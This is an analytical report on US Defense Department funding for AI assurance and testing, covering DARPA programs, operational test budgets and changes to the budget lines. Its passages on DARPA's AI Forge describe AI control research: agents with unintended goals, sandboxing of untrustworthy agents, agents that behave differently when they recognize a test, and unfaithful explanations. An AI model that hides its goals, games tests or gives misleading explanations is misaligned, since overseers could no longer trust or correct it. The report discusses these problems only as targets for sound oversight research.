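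DARPA's Assured Autonomy program addressed the assurance of autonomous systems that keep learning. DARPA's figures for the program total $58.8 million over fiscal 2018 to 2020. The program's monitors for unfamiliar conditions mattered because a proof holds only while its assumptions are true. People still had to choose the right safety property to prove, since a vehicle that provably never hits an obstacle may do so by staying still.

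In June 2022, DARPA issued a solicitation titled *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. According to the news site MeriTalk's summary of DARPA's reasoning, machine learning from data lacks transparency and robustness, and needs unsustainable amounts of data and computing. Systems based on written rules and symbols are easier to assure but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR therefore funds hybrids of the two, in the hope that the symbolic part will make the learned part easier to check.

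CLARA, which DARPA announced in early 2026, addresses a similar problem at an earlier stage of research. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by program manager Grosof (2026), describes it as exploratory basic research on foundations for learning and reasoning "that can provide high assurance". Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* lists neural networks and reinforcement learning among the learning methods, and classical logic and logic programs among the reasoning methods. Researchers are supposed to combine these methods in layers.

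Guarantees for the parts of a system do not automatically give a useful guarantee for the whole. Suppose a reasoning program draws a valid conclusion from ten facts, each supplied by a neural network with a 1 percent chance of error. The logic adds no errors, but in the worst case the ten chances of error add up, so the only general guarantee is that all ten facts will be true at least 90 percent of the time. With 50 facts, the guarantee falls to 50 percent. A stronger guarantee requires knowing how the errors are related, or using a reasoning method that can detect conflicting facts.

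DARPA (2026) had to amend the call because the boundary between learning and reasoning was unclear. One technique, Bayesian logic programs, had appeared on both the learning list and the reasoning list. The amendment also moved the planned start to June 22, 2026.

CLARA's teams must produce open-source software that demonstrates their methods, and show that the methods scale to large problems and adapt quickly to unfamiliar data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. DARPA (2026) told applicants it did not expect proposals to contain even controlled unclassified information, so CLARA should leave a far better public record than SABER. But because CLARA is basic research, it will not show that any particular weapon is safe.

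DARPA was funding Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2018, then solicited proposals for ANSR in 2022 and CLARA in 2026. This series of programs suggests that DARPA considers guarantees for learning systems important and unsolved. It is weak evidence about progress, because an agency may start a new program after either a failure or a promising result.

### Explanation and human trust

An AI system's explanation of its decision can be convincing but false. A system might highlight a truck's wheels as its reason for identifying a vehicle when the decision depended on the road underneath. An explanation that makes a user more confident in a wrong answer makes the system more dangerous. Satisfaction surveys are therefore not enough to test explanations, and tests have to measure whether people make better decisions.

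DARPA's figures for its Explainable AI program total $62.3 million over fiscal 2018 to 2020, slightly more than for Assured Autonomy. The agency now has more demanding goals for this research, set out in *AI Forge*, a June 2026 report it wrote with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that works on AI testing and standards. In DARPA's view, many existing methods give only correlations, showing that some feature mattered. DARPA wants causal evidence about the mechanisms inside a model. Researchers could get this by changing one internal part and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. If it does, they have a testable account of the decision and some basis for predicting what the model will do under stress.

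DARPA also warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. Explainable AI dealt with the same danger, but the problem has grown because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, and an AI agent can take many steps before anyone looks at the result.

### Measuring what a system can do

Showing that a system rarely fails takes many tests. If the system passes n independent trials without a failure, its developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

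Even this calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. A drone that passes 3,000 trials in a desert may fail in snow. A military system also faces opponents who look for the conditions under which it fails.

DARPA's AI Quantified program looks for mathematical guarantees of an AI system's capability. To be useful in combat, such a guarantee would have to cover untested situations, which would require a theory of how performance changes from one situation to another. A guarantee of capability also would not establish whether the system should be doing the task at all. DARPA approached that question separately in January 2024, with its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024).

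AI Quantified's yearly funding is hard to establish. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* summarizes a new DARPA basic research element with a fiscal 2026 request of $360.5 million. It lists "AI assurance" among the element's efforts, which may be a general description of AI Quantified. The summary gives no separate figure for this work, and the assurance share can't be estimated from the total because the element also covers subjects as distant as new materials and infection prevention.

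DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that current benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in the real world, and that a capable agent may behave differently once it recognizes a test. The second problem undermines the statistics above, because if a system can tell a trial from real use, 3,000 successful trials may reveal very little about what it will do afterwards.

### Test facilities and monitoring

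Most test facilities belong to separate organizations with their own budget lines, while DARPA's assurance programs fund exercises such as SABER's. None of the DARPA programs above focuses mainly on monitoring systems after they are fielded, though Assured Autonomy included some work on it.

*AI Forge* gives monitoring more attention. DARPA wants tools that can trace a failure back through a long series of interactions, even when investigators cannot see inside the model. The source may be a small error or a gradual drift in behavior. DARPA also wants ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working, which is difficult because they must act quickly on incomplete information without stopping a mission unnecessarily.

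### What the service laboratories add

According to the Department of War list, the three Army budget lines with AI in their titles had $17.0 million for basic research, $13.7 million for applied research and $37.5 million for advanced technology in fiscal 2026. The list shows no request for them for fiscal 2027. The titles do not show how much of the money was for assurance.

The Army funded its work on validating analyses of autonomous systems through a different budget line, for agile innovation and development. That line had $9.5 million in fiscal 2026 and also has no 2027 request. The validation work is only one task within it, so the Army was spending well under $9.5 million a year on the one laboratory effort here that can be identified as assurance. The work may continue under another title.

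Another possible source is the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Funding for its two research lines falls from $27.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $17.3 million in the 2027 request. The institute works on software quality in general, and the Department of War list does not show how much of the money is for AI.

### AI Forge and the AI Action Plan

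*AI Forge* is the most complete recent statement of which assurance problems the US government wants researchers to solve. It is a guide for university teams seeking funding under a program of the same name. DARPA, NSF and CAISI plan to give these teams access to the largest models and the computing power to study them. Its research challenges draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to update the guide every six months.

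The program's three parts are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA defines control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". The interpretability and control parts contain ten challenges, which fit roughly into the six-part division as follows.

| Challenge | What the research should produce | Main assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Tested accounts of which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Explanation |
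| Long-horizon failures | Ways to trace a late failure to an early cause | Monitoring |
| Automated interpretability | Explanations for different users, with checks that they are true | Explanation |
| Agent interpretability | A record of an agent's goals, plans and use of tools | Explanation |
| Evaluation of AI scientists | Ways to check results that exceed human expertise | Measurement |
| Verifiable steerability | Models that recognize their limits and ask for help | Verification |
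| Provenance | A record of a system's parts, including those that AI wrote | Security |
| Secure sandboxing | Strict, checkable limits on what an agent can do | Verification |
| Runtime control | Fast correction of an agent that departs from its orders | Monitoring |
| Predictive evaluation | Tests whose results predict performance in use | Measurement |

DARPA's earlier programs GARD and SABER deal with an outside enemy who attacks the system. Several of these newer challenges start instead from the possibility that an AI agent has learned goals its operators did not intend. For the sandboxing research, DARPA tells teams to assume that the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy".

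Approving every action before an agent takes it could make the agent too slow to use. DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest. This saves time, but its safety depends on correctly recognizing which actions are high-stakes.

DARPA argues that these problems need public funding because private companies neglect work with no immediate commercial payoff. The argument is stronger for some problems than for others. AI companies have good commercial reasons to stop agents from misbehaving, and several of them do interpretability research. They have less reason to study how an agent can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any of it.

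The three parts of AI Forge come directly from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for a technology development program on the same three subjects, led by DARPA together with CAISI and NSF. AI Forge is good evidence that this recommendation led to a real program, but how much funding resulted is much harder to determine.

In the Department of War list for fiscal 2027, no title of an Army research line or an Office of the Secretary of Defense line mentions interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness. DARPA's share of AI Forge would probably fall under one of the agency's broad program elements. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, for example, describes a DARPA element that covers AI, cyber technologies, electronics and quantum science, with a fiscal 2026 request of $345.6 million. Identifying AI Forge would require the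 component figures in DARPA's own fiscal 2027 budget book. Even that book may not show the full cost, because NSF and CAISI have budgets outside DoD.

DARPA requested $5.04 billion for fiscal 2027, 17 percent more than the $4.32 billion Congress enacted for 2026. The increase could fund AI Forge, but DARPA could also spend it on any of its other work.

A search of the 2027 titles for "assured" would find two lines called Trusted & Assured Microelectronics, with a combined request of $208 million. These lines concern the supply of trustworthy computer chips, not AI assurance. Counting them would also distort the trend in AI assurance funding, since their funding was $934 million in fiscal 2025.

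### Programs and money compared

The table gives program figures in millions of dollars. A dash means that no separate sum could be established.

| Problem | Program | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | Adversarial AI for RF | FY2019 | 9.0 requested |
| | GARD | Solicitation 2019; wind-down planned for FY2024 | – |
| | SABER | Solicitation 2025; awards February 2026 | 3.9 and 4.7, two contracts |
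| Verification | Assured Autonomy | FY2018–2020 | 15.7, 17.5, 25.6 |
| | ANSR | Solicitation 2022 | – |
| | CLARA | Start planned for June 2026 | – |
| Explanation and trust | Explainable AI | FY2018–2020 | 17.4, 18.8, 26.1 |
| | AI Forge, interpretability | Guide published June 2026 | – |
| Measurement | AI Quantified | – | – |
| | ASIMOV | Solicitation 2024 | – |
| Test facilities | Mostly separate test organizations | – | – |
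| Monitoring after fielding | Part of Assured Autonomy | FY2018–2020 | Included above |
| | AI Forge, parts of interpretability and control | Guide published June 2026 | – |

Programs marked with a dash may still have been large. GARD ran for several years and probably cost far more than the two SABER contracts. The table is therefore a better guide to which problems DARPA considered worth a program than to how DARPA ranked them.

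Monitoring after fielding has the weakest funding record, appearing as part of other programs with no money of its own. Research on assurance for generative AI and agents is also thin, because SABER excludes generative models and AI Forge, which does cover agents, has no identifiable budget line. The public record describes the problems with agents in detail but includes no figure for what DoD will spend on solving them.

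The programs above include almost no research on groups of autonomous machines. SABER's applicants can assume that each machine works alone, and none of the other programs is mainly about how errors spread from one machine to another. Meanwhile, the Department of War list includes a fiscal 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly eleven times DARPA's entire request. Some of that money may well pay for assurance, but the line's title doesn't show how much. All but $1 billion of the request depends on mandatory funds.

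## How much goes to testing military AI before and after it is fielded?

DoD's research budget has no line for testing AI, so there is no public total. It has separate lines for test ranges, test technology and independent evaluation, but these cover weapons of every kind. For fiscal 2027, DoD requested much more for test technology and two-thirds less for the office that independently evaluates weapons.

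### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers look for faults in a system they are still building and check whether it meets its specifications. Operational testing usually comes later. Ordinary military users try the system in conditions close to combat, and evaluators outside the program office judge whether it works well enough and whether a unit can keep it running. Congress requires initial operational tests before a major weapon program moves beyond low-rate production. Live fire testing measures how well a weapon destroys its target and how well a vehicle or aircraft survives a hit.

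For a drone whose software recognizes armored vehicles, engineers in developmental testing might measure the error rate on new images and then on flights over known targets. In an operational test, a regular unit would fly the drone against decoys and jamming while its operators handled other duties. A drone with a low error rate in the first test could still perform poorly in the second if operators ignore its correct warnings and trust its wrong ones.

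A weapon program usually pays for its developmental testing, and for much of its operational testing, from its own development budget. Separate budget lines pay to run the test ranges and the permanent test organizations. For fiscal 2026, HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* lists a request of $13.9 million for the line that funds the Air Force's operational test center, and HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation Capability* lists $30.9 million for the Navy's equivalent. These sums could not cover realistic trials of every new aircraft and ship, so most of the cost must fall on other lines.

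Spending on tests after a system enters service is harder to trace. A retrained AI model can behave differently from the version that evaluators tested, so a significant update calls for new tests. The budget books usually combine the cost of those tests with the cost of the upgrade. In the Department of War list for fiscal 2027, no line title under the Army or the Office of the Secretary of Defense mentions monitoring AI in service. The Navy has two lines for "Automated Test and Re-Test", which sounds like work that frequent software updates need, but neither has AI in its title. Their combined request is $105.7 million, 27 percent less than in 2026.

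### Who pays for testing outside the weapon programs

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the services' operational tests. Congress created the office in 1983, and the director sets policy for these tests across DoD, according to the department. The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) invests in test ranges and new test technology. A smaller budget line funds central work on developmental testing, and each service has its own test lines.

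The table, based on the Department of War list, gives the main budget lines in millions of dollars. The 2026 column includes money from the 2025 reconciliation law.

| Funder | Lines counted | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Its whole appropriation | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| TRMC | Test science and technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| TRMC | Central test investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
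| TRMC | Joint test network | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Developmental test and evaluation | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Army | Seven lines for ranges, targets, threat simulators, instruments and evaluation | 910.0 | 1,045.0 | 841.2 |

TRMC's three lines together rise from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025 to $5.2 billion in the fiscal 2027 request. Test science and technology accounts for 90 percent of the increase, and the list includes no reason for its growth. Some of the money could pay for better ways to test AI, but DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* describes shortages in facilities for hypersonic missiles, laser weapons, satellites and cyber operations, any of which could absorb a large sum. A count of AI assurance spending should therefore exclude the test science and technology line until project descriptions show how much of it is for AI assurance.

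The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), DoD's central AI office, develops shared test tools for other organizations. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software tools for testing machine learning models, beginning with models that recognize objects in images. A program office can use these tools to test how well a model handles blurred pictures or deliberate attacks, without writing its own test software. This could save considerable money because many programs face the same problems with image recognition. Programs still need realistic test data and a decision about what error rate is acceptable for a particular mission.

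JATIC has no budget line of its own. Funding for lines with CDAO in the title falls from $349.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $11.2 million in the 2027 request. Over the same period, funding for Alpha-1, which began as CDAO's program for shared AI infrastructure, rises from $48.5 million to $1.47 billion. The office's work has moved between lines, so neither trend shows whether DoD is spending more or less on AI test tools.

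Slides from the Department of War (2026) show CDAO and TRMC under DoD's chief technology officer, along with DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. DOT&E is not part of that group. This arrangement may help developers get test tools early. But the official responsible for those tools also has an interest in getting new technology into service, which makes a separate evaluator more valuable.

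### The operational test appropriation

DOT&E gets its money from an appropriation called Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense, which has three lines. The figures are again in millions of dollars and come from the Department of War list.

| Line | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
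| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **348.7** | **336.1** | **112.4** |

This appropriation falls by $223.8 million between 2026 and 2027 while total RDT&E rises from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, so DOT&E's share drops from 16 cents in every $100 to 3 cents. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the 2027 total includes $41.8 billion for a defense industrial base line, much of which probably pays for things that don't need operational testing. Without any mandatory funds, the share still falls steeply, from 23 cents to 5 cents.

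The request for the main operational test line is also 26 percent below the Department of Defense's earlier forecast. In its fiscal 2025 budget, the department projected $137.8 million for the line in 2027.

The budget line that drops to zero may matter most for AI, because evaluators need new methods for systems that learn and this line is a natural place to fund them. HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* describes the line's purpose as managing and modernizing test policy, processes and methods across DoD. It does not show how much of the $76.5 million went to AI.

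### A cut or a transfer?

Some of the live fire money appears to have moved from DOT&E to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. DOT&E's live fire line is PE 0605131OTE. The 2027 list has a new line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense called Live Fire Testing, PE 0605131D8Z, with a request of $9.0 million. The two codes differ only in the suffix for the organization, which is strong evidence of a transfer.

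The request includes $23.1 million for a second new line, Weaponeering Code Sustainment. Weaponeering means working out which weapon, and how many, a force needs to destroy a given target. Live fire tests produce data for these calculations, so this line may have taken over more of DOT&E's former work, though its title and number are not proof of that.

The two new lines total $32.1 million, or 14 percent of the fall in DOT&E's appropriation. Even if both took over live fire work, funding for it would drop from $108.1 million to $43.1 million. It is unclear where, if anywhere, the other $191.7 million of the fall went. The main operational test line also shrinks, so DoD did not simply merge the discontinued analysis line into it.

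TRMC's test science and technology line grows by $2.2 billion in the same year and could easily have absorbed the rest, but the R-1 contains only titles and sums, so it can't confirm this. The fall is probably part transfer and part cut, in unknown proportions that the R-2 exhibits for DOT&E's three lines should show. Any test money transferred to the chief technology officer would no longer pay for evaluation by an independent office.

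The 2025 staff reductions at DOT&E may explain the 2027 request. On May 27, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require and reduce its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the results, but neither GAO's letter to Congress nor the R-1 attributes the request to the reorganization.

The timing is another reason for caution. The Department of Defense probably prepared most of its fiscal 2026 request before the order, although the request reached Congress afterward, in June 2025. It sought $416.1 million for operational testing, including $98 million in mandatory funds. Salaries alone cannot explain the later fall. The office had 44 fewer authorized civilian positions in January 2026 than in May 2025, which would account for $11 million even at an assumed cost of $250,000 each. Dropping whole functions could save much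 more, since the office also pays for outside analysis.

### Testing money compared with autonomy money

The largest identifiable sum for autonomy in the 2027 request is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The table compares this with three measures of test funding. Each row includes the money in the row above.

| Test money counted, FY2027 request | Millions of dollars | Per $1,000 for the autonomy line | Per $1,000, without mandatory funds |
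|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's appropriation | 112.4 | 2 | 112 |
| Plus TRMC, developmental test and new live fire lines | 5,379.0 | 99 | 5,379 |
| Plus seven Army lines | 6,220.2 | 114 | 6,220 |

On the narrowest measure, DoD requested about $2 for independent operational testing for every $1,000 it requested for the autonomy line. All the test money in the table is in the regular request, but 98 percent of the autonomy money depends on Congress passing a separate reconciliation law. Without that law, the broader measures of test money would be several times the autonomy line.

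These ratios do not measure how thoroughly DoD tests autonomous weapons. The test lines also fund testing of tanks, submarines and satellites, so counting them in full overstates the money available for testing autonomy. A ratio for AI testing alone cannot be calculated from line titles, because none of them identifies such work.

The table probably undercounts testing by more than it overcounts it, because weapon programs pay for so much of their own testing. The Missile Defense Agency's budget gives an idea of the scale because, unusually, it puts much of its test money in separate lines. For 2027, the agency requested $1.75 billion across five of its lines for tests and targets, which is 14 percent of its RDT&E request and almost 16 times DOT&E's appropriation. Missile defense tests are unusually expensive because a single one can use up both an interceptor and a target, so 14 percent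 is a poor estimate for drones. But if the autonomous warfare group spent even 5 percent of its request on testing, that would be $2.7 billion, and none of it would appear in the table.

The ratio for DOT&E is more useful as a measure of outside scrutiny. A program can fund thousands of its own test flights, but an independent judgment of the results has to come from outside the program. DOT&E's appropriation is the R-1's clearest figure for funding of that judgment, though the services' operational test agencies are also somewhat independent of program offices.

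### Who is left to evaluate the tests

DOT&E had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, according to GAO. The land warfare group went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5. The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. The number of programs per position still rose, from about 3.0 before the reductions to 3.8 in January 2026.

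DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual weapon programs, told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach military units with undocumented shortcomings. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers have an interest in the size of their office, but the staffing figures are consistent with their account.

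They also worried that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational and live fire testing requirements. The middle tier is a faster route for prototypes and for equipment that DoD wants to field quickly. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee such programs. Because software and drones change every few months, a fast route is attractive for them, and an autonomous weapon could reach units this way with less outside testing than a conventional aircraft would get.

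Neither the staffing figures nor GAO's summary covers AI separately, but DOT&E wants more people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also plans to study the test workforce across DoD to find out which skills the recent reductions removed.

The physical facilities have gaps as well. DOT&E wants ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with enough radio spectrum and instruments to record how they affect a mission. Such ranges would help test how groups of machines behave, which DARPA's named assurance programs mostly leave aside. DOT&E's discussion of ranges does not include a cost for this work.

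Live trials alone will not be enough, because a program may need thousands of them to show that failures are rare, and safety rules, cost and range time limit how many it can fly. DOT&E therefore recommends investing in a simulated range for autonomous systems. Some tests on the range would run only the system's software in a simulated environment. Others would feed simulated sensor data to the real onboard computer and could reveal timing and hardware faults that software-only tests would miss.

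A simulation is useful only if it resembles real conditions closely enough. An image recognition model might do well on computer-generated pictures but fail on real ones because real smoke or mud looks different. Evaluators have to compare simulated results with live ones before relying on the simulation, so they still have to pay for some live trials, which are more expensive. DOT&E warns that rival powers are now developing weapons faster than DoD can produce validated, detailed models of them.

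In a separate review of weapon testing policy, GAO made 13 recommendations to DoD. It wants testers to help plan a program from the start, users to give feedback throughout, and testing to happen in repeated rounds. Some of those rounds would use a digital twin, a computer model of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. This approach suits AI better than one large test before production because the software will keep changing. DoD agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

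DOT&E must also report to Congress each year on the previous fiscal year's tests. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) can show whether evaluators tested a particular weapon, while the budget books show money for testing in general.

### What Congress proposed for fiscal 2027

The House version of the annual defense authorization bill, posted on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, has two sections directly related to these problems. Section 212 concerns deputy directors for DOT&E, which lost its senior deputy positions in the 2025 reorganization. Section 215 concerns a test repository and regional test hubs under TRMC.

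GAO asked whether DoD should have its own repository of digital test data. DOT&E relies on one managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. For AI, a permanent repository would let evaluators test a new version of a model on the cases the old one failed. They would have to keep some of the data from developers, who could otherwise train the model on it. Regional hubs could give more programs access to test facilities, but someone independent would still have to judge the results.

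The $112.4 million requested for DOT&E in 2027 may not be the final figure. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the office $18 million more in regular funds than DoD had requested. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 request in mid-2026, Congress had passed neither the authorization bill, which sets policy and recommends funding, nor the appropriations act, which provides the money.

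Congress can also affect testing without changing the budget lines for it. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less in regular funds than DoD had requested for a selection of major weapon systems. Because those programs pay for many of their own tests, their managers could respond to a smaller budget by buying less equipment, delaying work or testing less.

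## What happens to the record when programs are renamed or merged?

The fiscal 2026 request lists no funding for 13 DARPA research lines that had received $4.0 billion the year before, and it adds eight new lines with $4.4 billion in regular funds. The 13 include Defense Research Sciences and Information and Communications Technology, the source of many of the DARPA figures above. Both fall to zero on a chart, but much of the work continued under other line numbers, so anyone building a long series has to trace where it went.

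### Five changes that look alike

A budget line can stop for several reasons, and the R-1 looks much the same for all of them.

| Change | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| New name or number for the same work | Operational Energy Capability Improvement: $155.6 million in FY2025 as 0604055D8Z, $168.3 million requested for FY2026 as 0603055D8Z | The same title or description |
| Merger | DARPA's two basic research lines become one in FY2026 | Transfer notes in the R-2 exhibits |
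| Split | DARPA's Materials and Biological Technology, probably | Its components appear under several new lines |
| Transfer to another account | Part of live fire testing leaves the operational test appropriation in FY2027 | A matching line in another account |
| Real end or start | Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System, an Army drone: $127.9 million in FY2025, then nothing | A statement that the work is finished or canceled |

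A line can also keep its number but move to another budget activity. Line 0604122D8Z in the Department of War's fiscal 2026 list funds work on connecting forces across the services. It has $359.1 million under activity 5 in fiscal 2024 and $301.3 million under activity 6 in fiscal 2025. The work would seem to have ended to anyone who totaled only activity 5.

DARPA's small-business line is blank until the fiscal year is over because DoD funds it from other research lines after Congress has appropriated the money. The June 2025 list shows $129.4 million in actual funding for fiscal 2024 and a blank for fiscal 2025. The next list, from April 2026, shows $130.1 million for fiscal 2025. Mixing actual and enacted figures can therefore make the line seem to end and restart every year.

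### DARPA's new structure

The table compares DARPA's research lines before and after the restructuring, in millions of dollars. It leaves out $350 million that DoD sought through the 2025 reconciliation law.

| Budget activity | Old lines | FY2025 enacted | New lines | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2 | 382.3 | 1 | 360.5 | −6% |
| Applied research | 5 | 1,573.4 | 4 | 1,746.2 | +11% |
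| Advanced technology development | 6 | 2,062.4 | 3 | 2,329.8 | +13% |
| **Total** | **13** | **4,018.1** | **8** | **4,436.5** | **+10%** |

The R-1 gives no reason for the change. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance*, a commercial summary of one new element, comes closest to explaining it, describing DARPA as consolidating related efforts to streamline them. The new titles suggest that DARPA may also have wanted to organize applied research around military purposes. It used to organize this research mostly by technical field, such as electronics or biomedical technology. Three of the four new titles are closer to military purposes: Access and Awareness, Warfighting Performance, and Effects. The fourth is Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics.

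This matters for assurance because a program on reliable machine learning clearly belonged under information technology, but under the new titles DARPA could put it wherever the AI system would be useful.

A provisional crosswalk, again in millions of dollars, looks like this.

| New element | FY2026 request | Likely sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Opportunities (0601122E) | 360.5 | Defense Research Sciences (0601101E); Basic Operational Medical Research Science (0601117E) | High |
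| Access and Awareness (0602023E) | 100.8 | Unclear | Low |
| Warfighting Performance (0602024E) | 278.1 | Biomedical Technology (0602115E); part of Materials and Biological Technology (0602715E) | Fairly high |
| Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics (0602025E) | 1,347.0 | Probably Electronics Technology (0602716E) and parts of other elements | Low |
| Effects (0602026E) | 20.3 | Unclear | Low |
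| DARPA Advanced Technology Development (0603467E) | 1,643.5 | Network-Centric Warfare Technology (0603766E) and other work | High for the named source |
| Advanced Complex Systems (0603468E) | 350.7 | Unclear | Low |
| Advanced Enabling Technologies (0603469E) | 335.6 | Possibly Advanced Electronics Technologies (0603739E) and Command, Control and Communications Systems (0603760E) | Low |

Basic research is the easiest part to match. Emerging Opportunities is the only new line in that budget activity, and HigherGov's summary describes it as consolidating DARPA's earlier basic research. Comparing it only with Defense Research Sciences, which had $293.1 million in fiscal 2025, incorrectly gives a 23 percent increase. The medical line also merged into the new element, and including it changes the result to a 6 percent cut.

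The applied research lines are much harder to match, and they include the element that used to fund Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists no request for that element in fiscal 2026, after $364.8 million the year before. Even if the Effects line and the Access and Awareness line contained only work from the old element, $244 million of it would be unaccounted for. Warfighting Performance is for biology and medicine, so DARPA must have put the remainder under Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics, moved it to another budget activity or stopped funding it.

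Tactical Technology was probably split too. HigherGov's *Tactical Technology* lists naval, land, air and space systems along with information analytics, and none of the new applied research titles covers that combination. HigherGov's *Effects* describes research on physical and non-physical ways to weaken an enemy, which may include some of that work.

Forecast International, a defense market research firm, offers a partial guide for advanced technology development. Its *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) traces Network-Centric Warfare Technology to two projects in the new DARPA Advanced Technology Development element, DAT-01 (a request of $445.3 million) and DAT-06 ($974.0 million). Together they are 64 percent larger than the old element was in fiscal 2025, so they must contain other work or a lot of growth. Forecast International calls both projects new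 starts but also reports that they took over existing efforts, so a new start in the budget tables can be existing work under a new project number.

DAT-06 funds classified programs that the public budget books do not describe, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, and it accounts for 59 percent of the element's regular request. DARPA presumably had classified work in its old elements too, so the project is not evidence of more secrecy. But if an assurance program moved into DAT-06, outside readers could not tell whether it had moved or ended.

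The new structure has already changed. Congress gave Effects $13.7 million for fiscal 2026, but the Department of War's fiscal 2027 list has no request for it. A crosswalk made in 2025 therefore needed an update within a year.

### The AI office and its budget lines

DoD has renamed its central AI office twice and moved it within the department at least once. It set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, then merged it with other data and digital offices in 2022 to form CDAO. In 2025 DoD moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's chief technology officer.

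The office's budget lines changed at about the same time. The table lists the main lines that carry the office's name or appear to belong to it, in millions of dollars, excluding reconciliation money.

| Line | FY2024 actual | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO intelligence work (0604124D8Z) | 45.3 | – | – |
| CDAO demonstration and validation (0604123D8Z) | 340.9 | 383.0 | 9.2 |
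| Alpha-1 (0604133D8Z) | 52.9 | 53.3 | 441.8 |
| CDAO activities (0606135D8Z) | 13.0 | 9.3 | – |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities (0608140D8Z) | – | – | 402.8 |
| **Total** | **452.1** | **445.5** | **853.8** |

The CDAO activities line goes blank in the year that Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, a software pilot line, appears. The old line's $9.3 million could have supplied only about 2 percent of the new line's funding, too little to treat the new line as its successor.

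The demonstration line is a better candidate because it loses $373.8 million, but that loss more closely matches the $388.5 million gained in the same year by Alpha-1, the shared AI infrastructure program. The same money cannot have paid for both increases. The group grows by $408 million, so either DoD wanted much more for AI or it moved work in from somewhere else. Because software pilot lines are not limited to research, some of the money may have come from procurement or operation and maintenance.

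Anyone tracking the office should therefore add these lines together and note that the 2026 jump may be partly a transfer. Congress provided $387.2 million for the software pilot line in fiscal 2026, and DoD requested $481.8 million for 2027. The office's test tools for machine learning could be funded through this line, Alpha-1 or both.

On November 13, 2026, DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Only the name changed, since existing programs and solicitations continue "uninterrupted under the new banner" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The order behind the renaming will cause more trouble for budget research, because in September President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official reports, websites, correspondence and job titles (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's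 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

The fiscal 2028 budget books will be the first since the order. If they use the new term, a search for "artificial intelligence" will falsely show a collapse in AI funding. Adding "super intelligence" to the search is easy, but adding "SI" could also return references to the international system of units. Vincent says the order does not change existing regulations, so the old and new terms will probably appear side by side for some time.

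The office has also become harder to track outside the budget. Its website now names only its head and principal deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System, its main command-and-control software. Organization charts help identify the office responsible for budget lines like Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, whose title does not name it.

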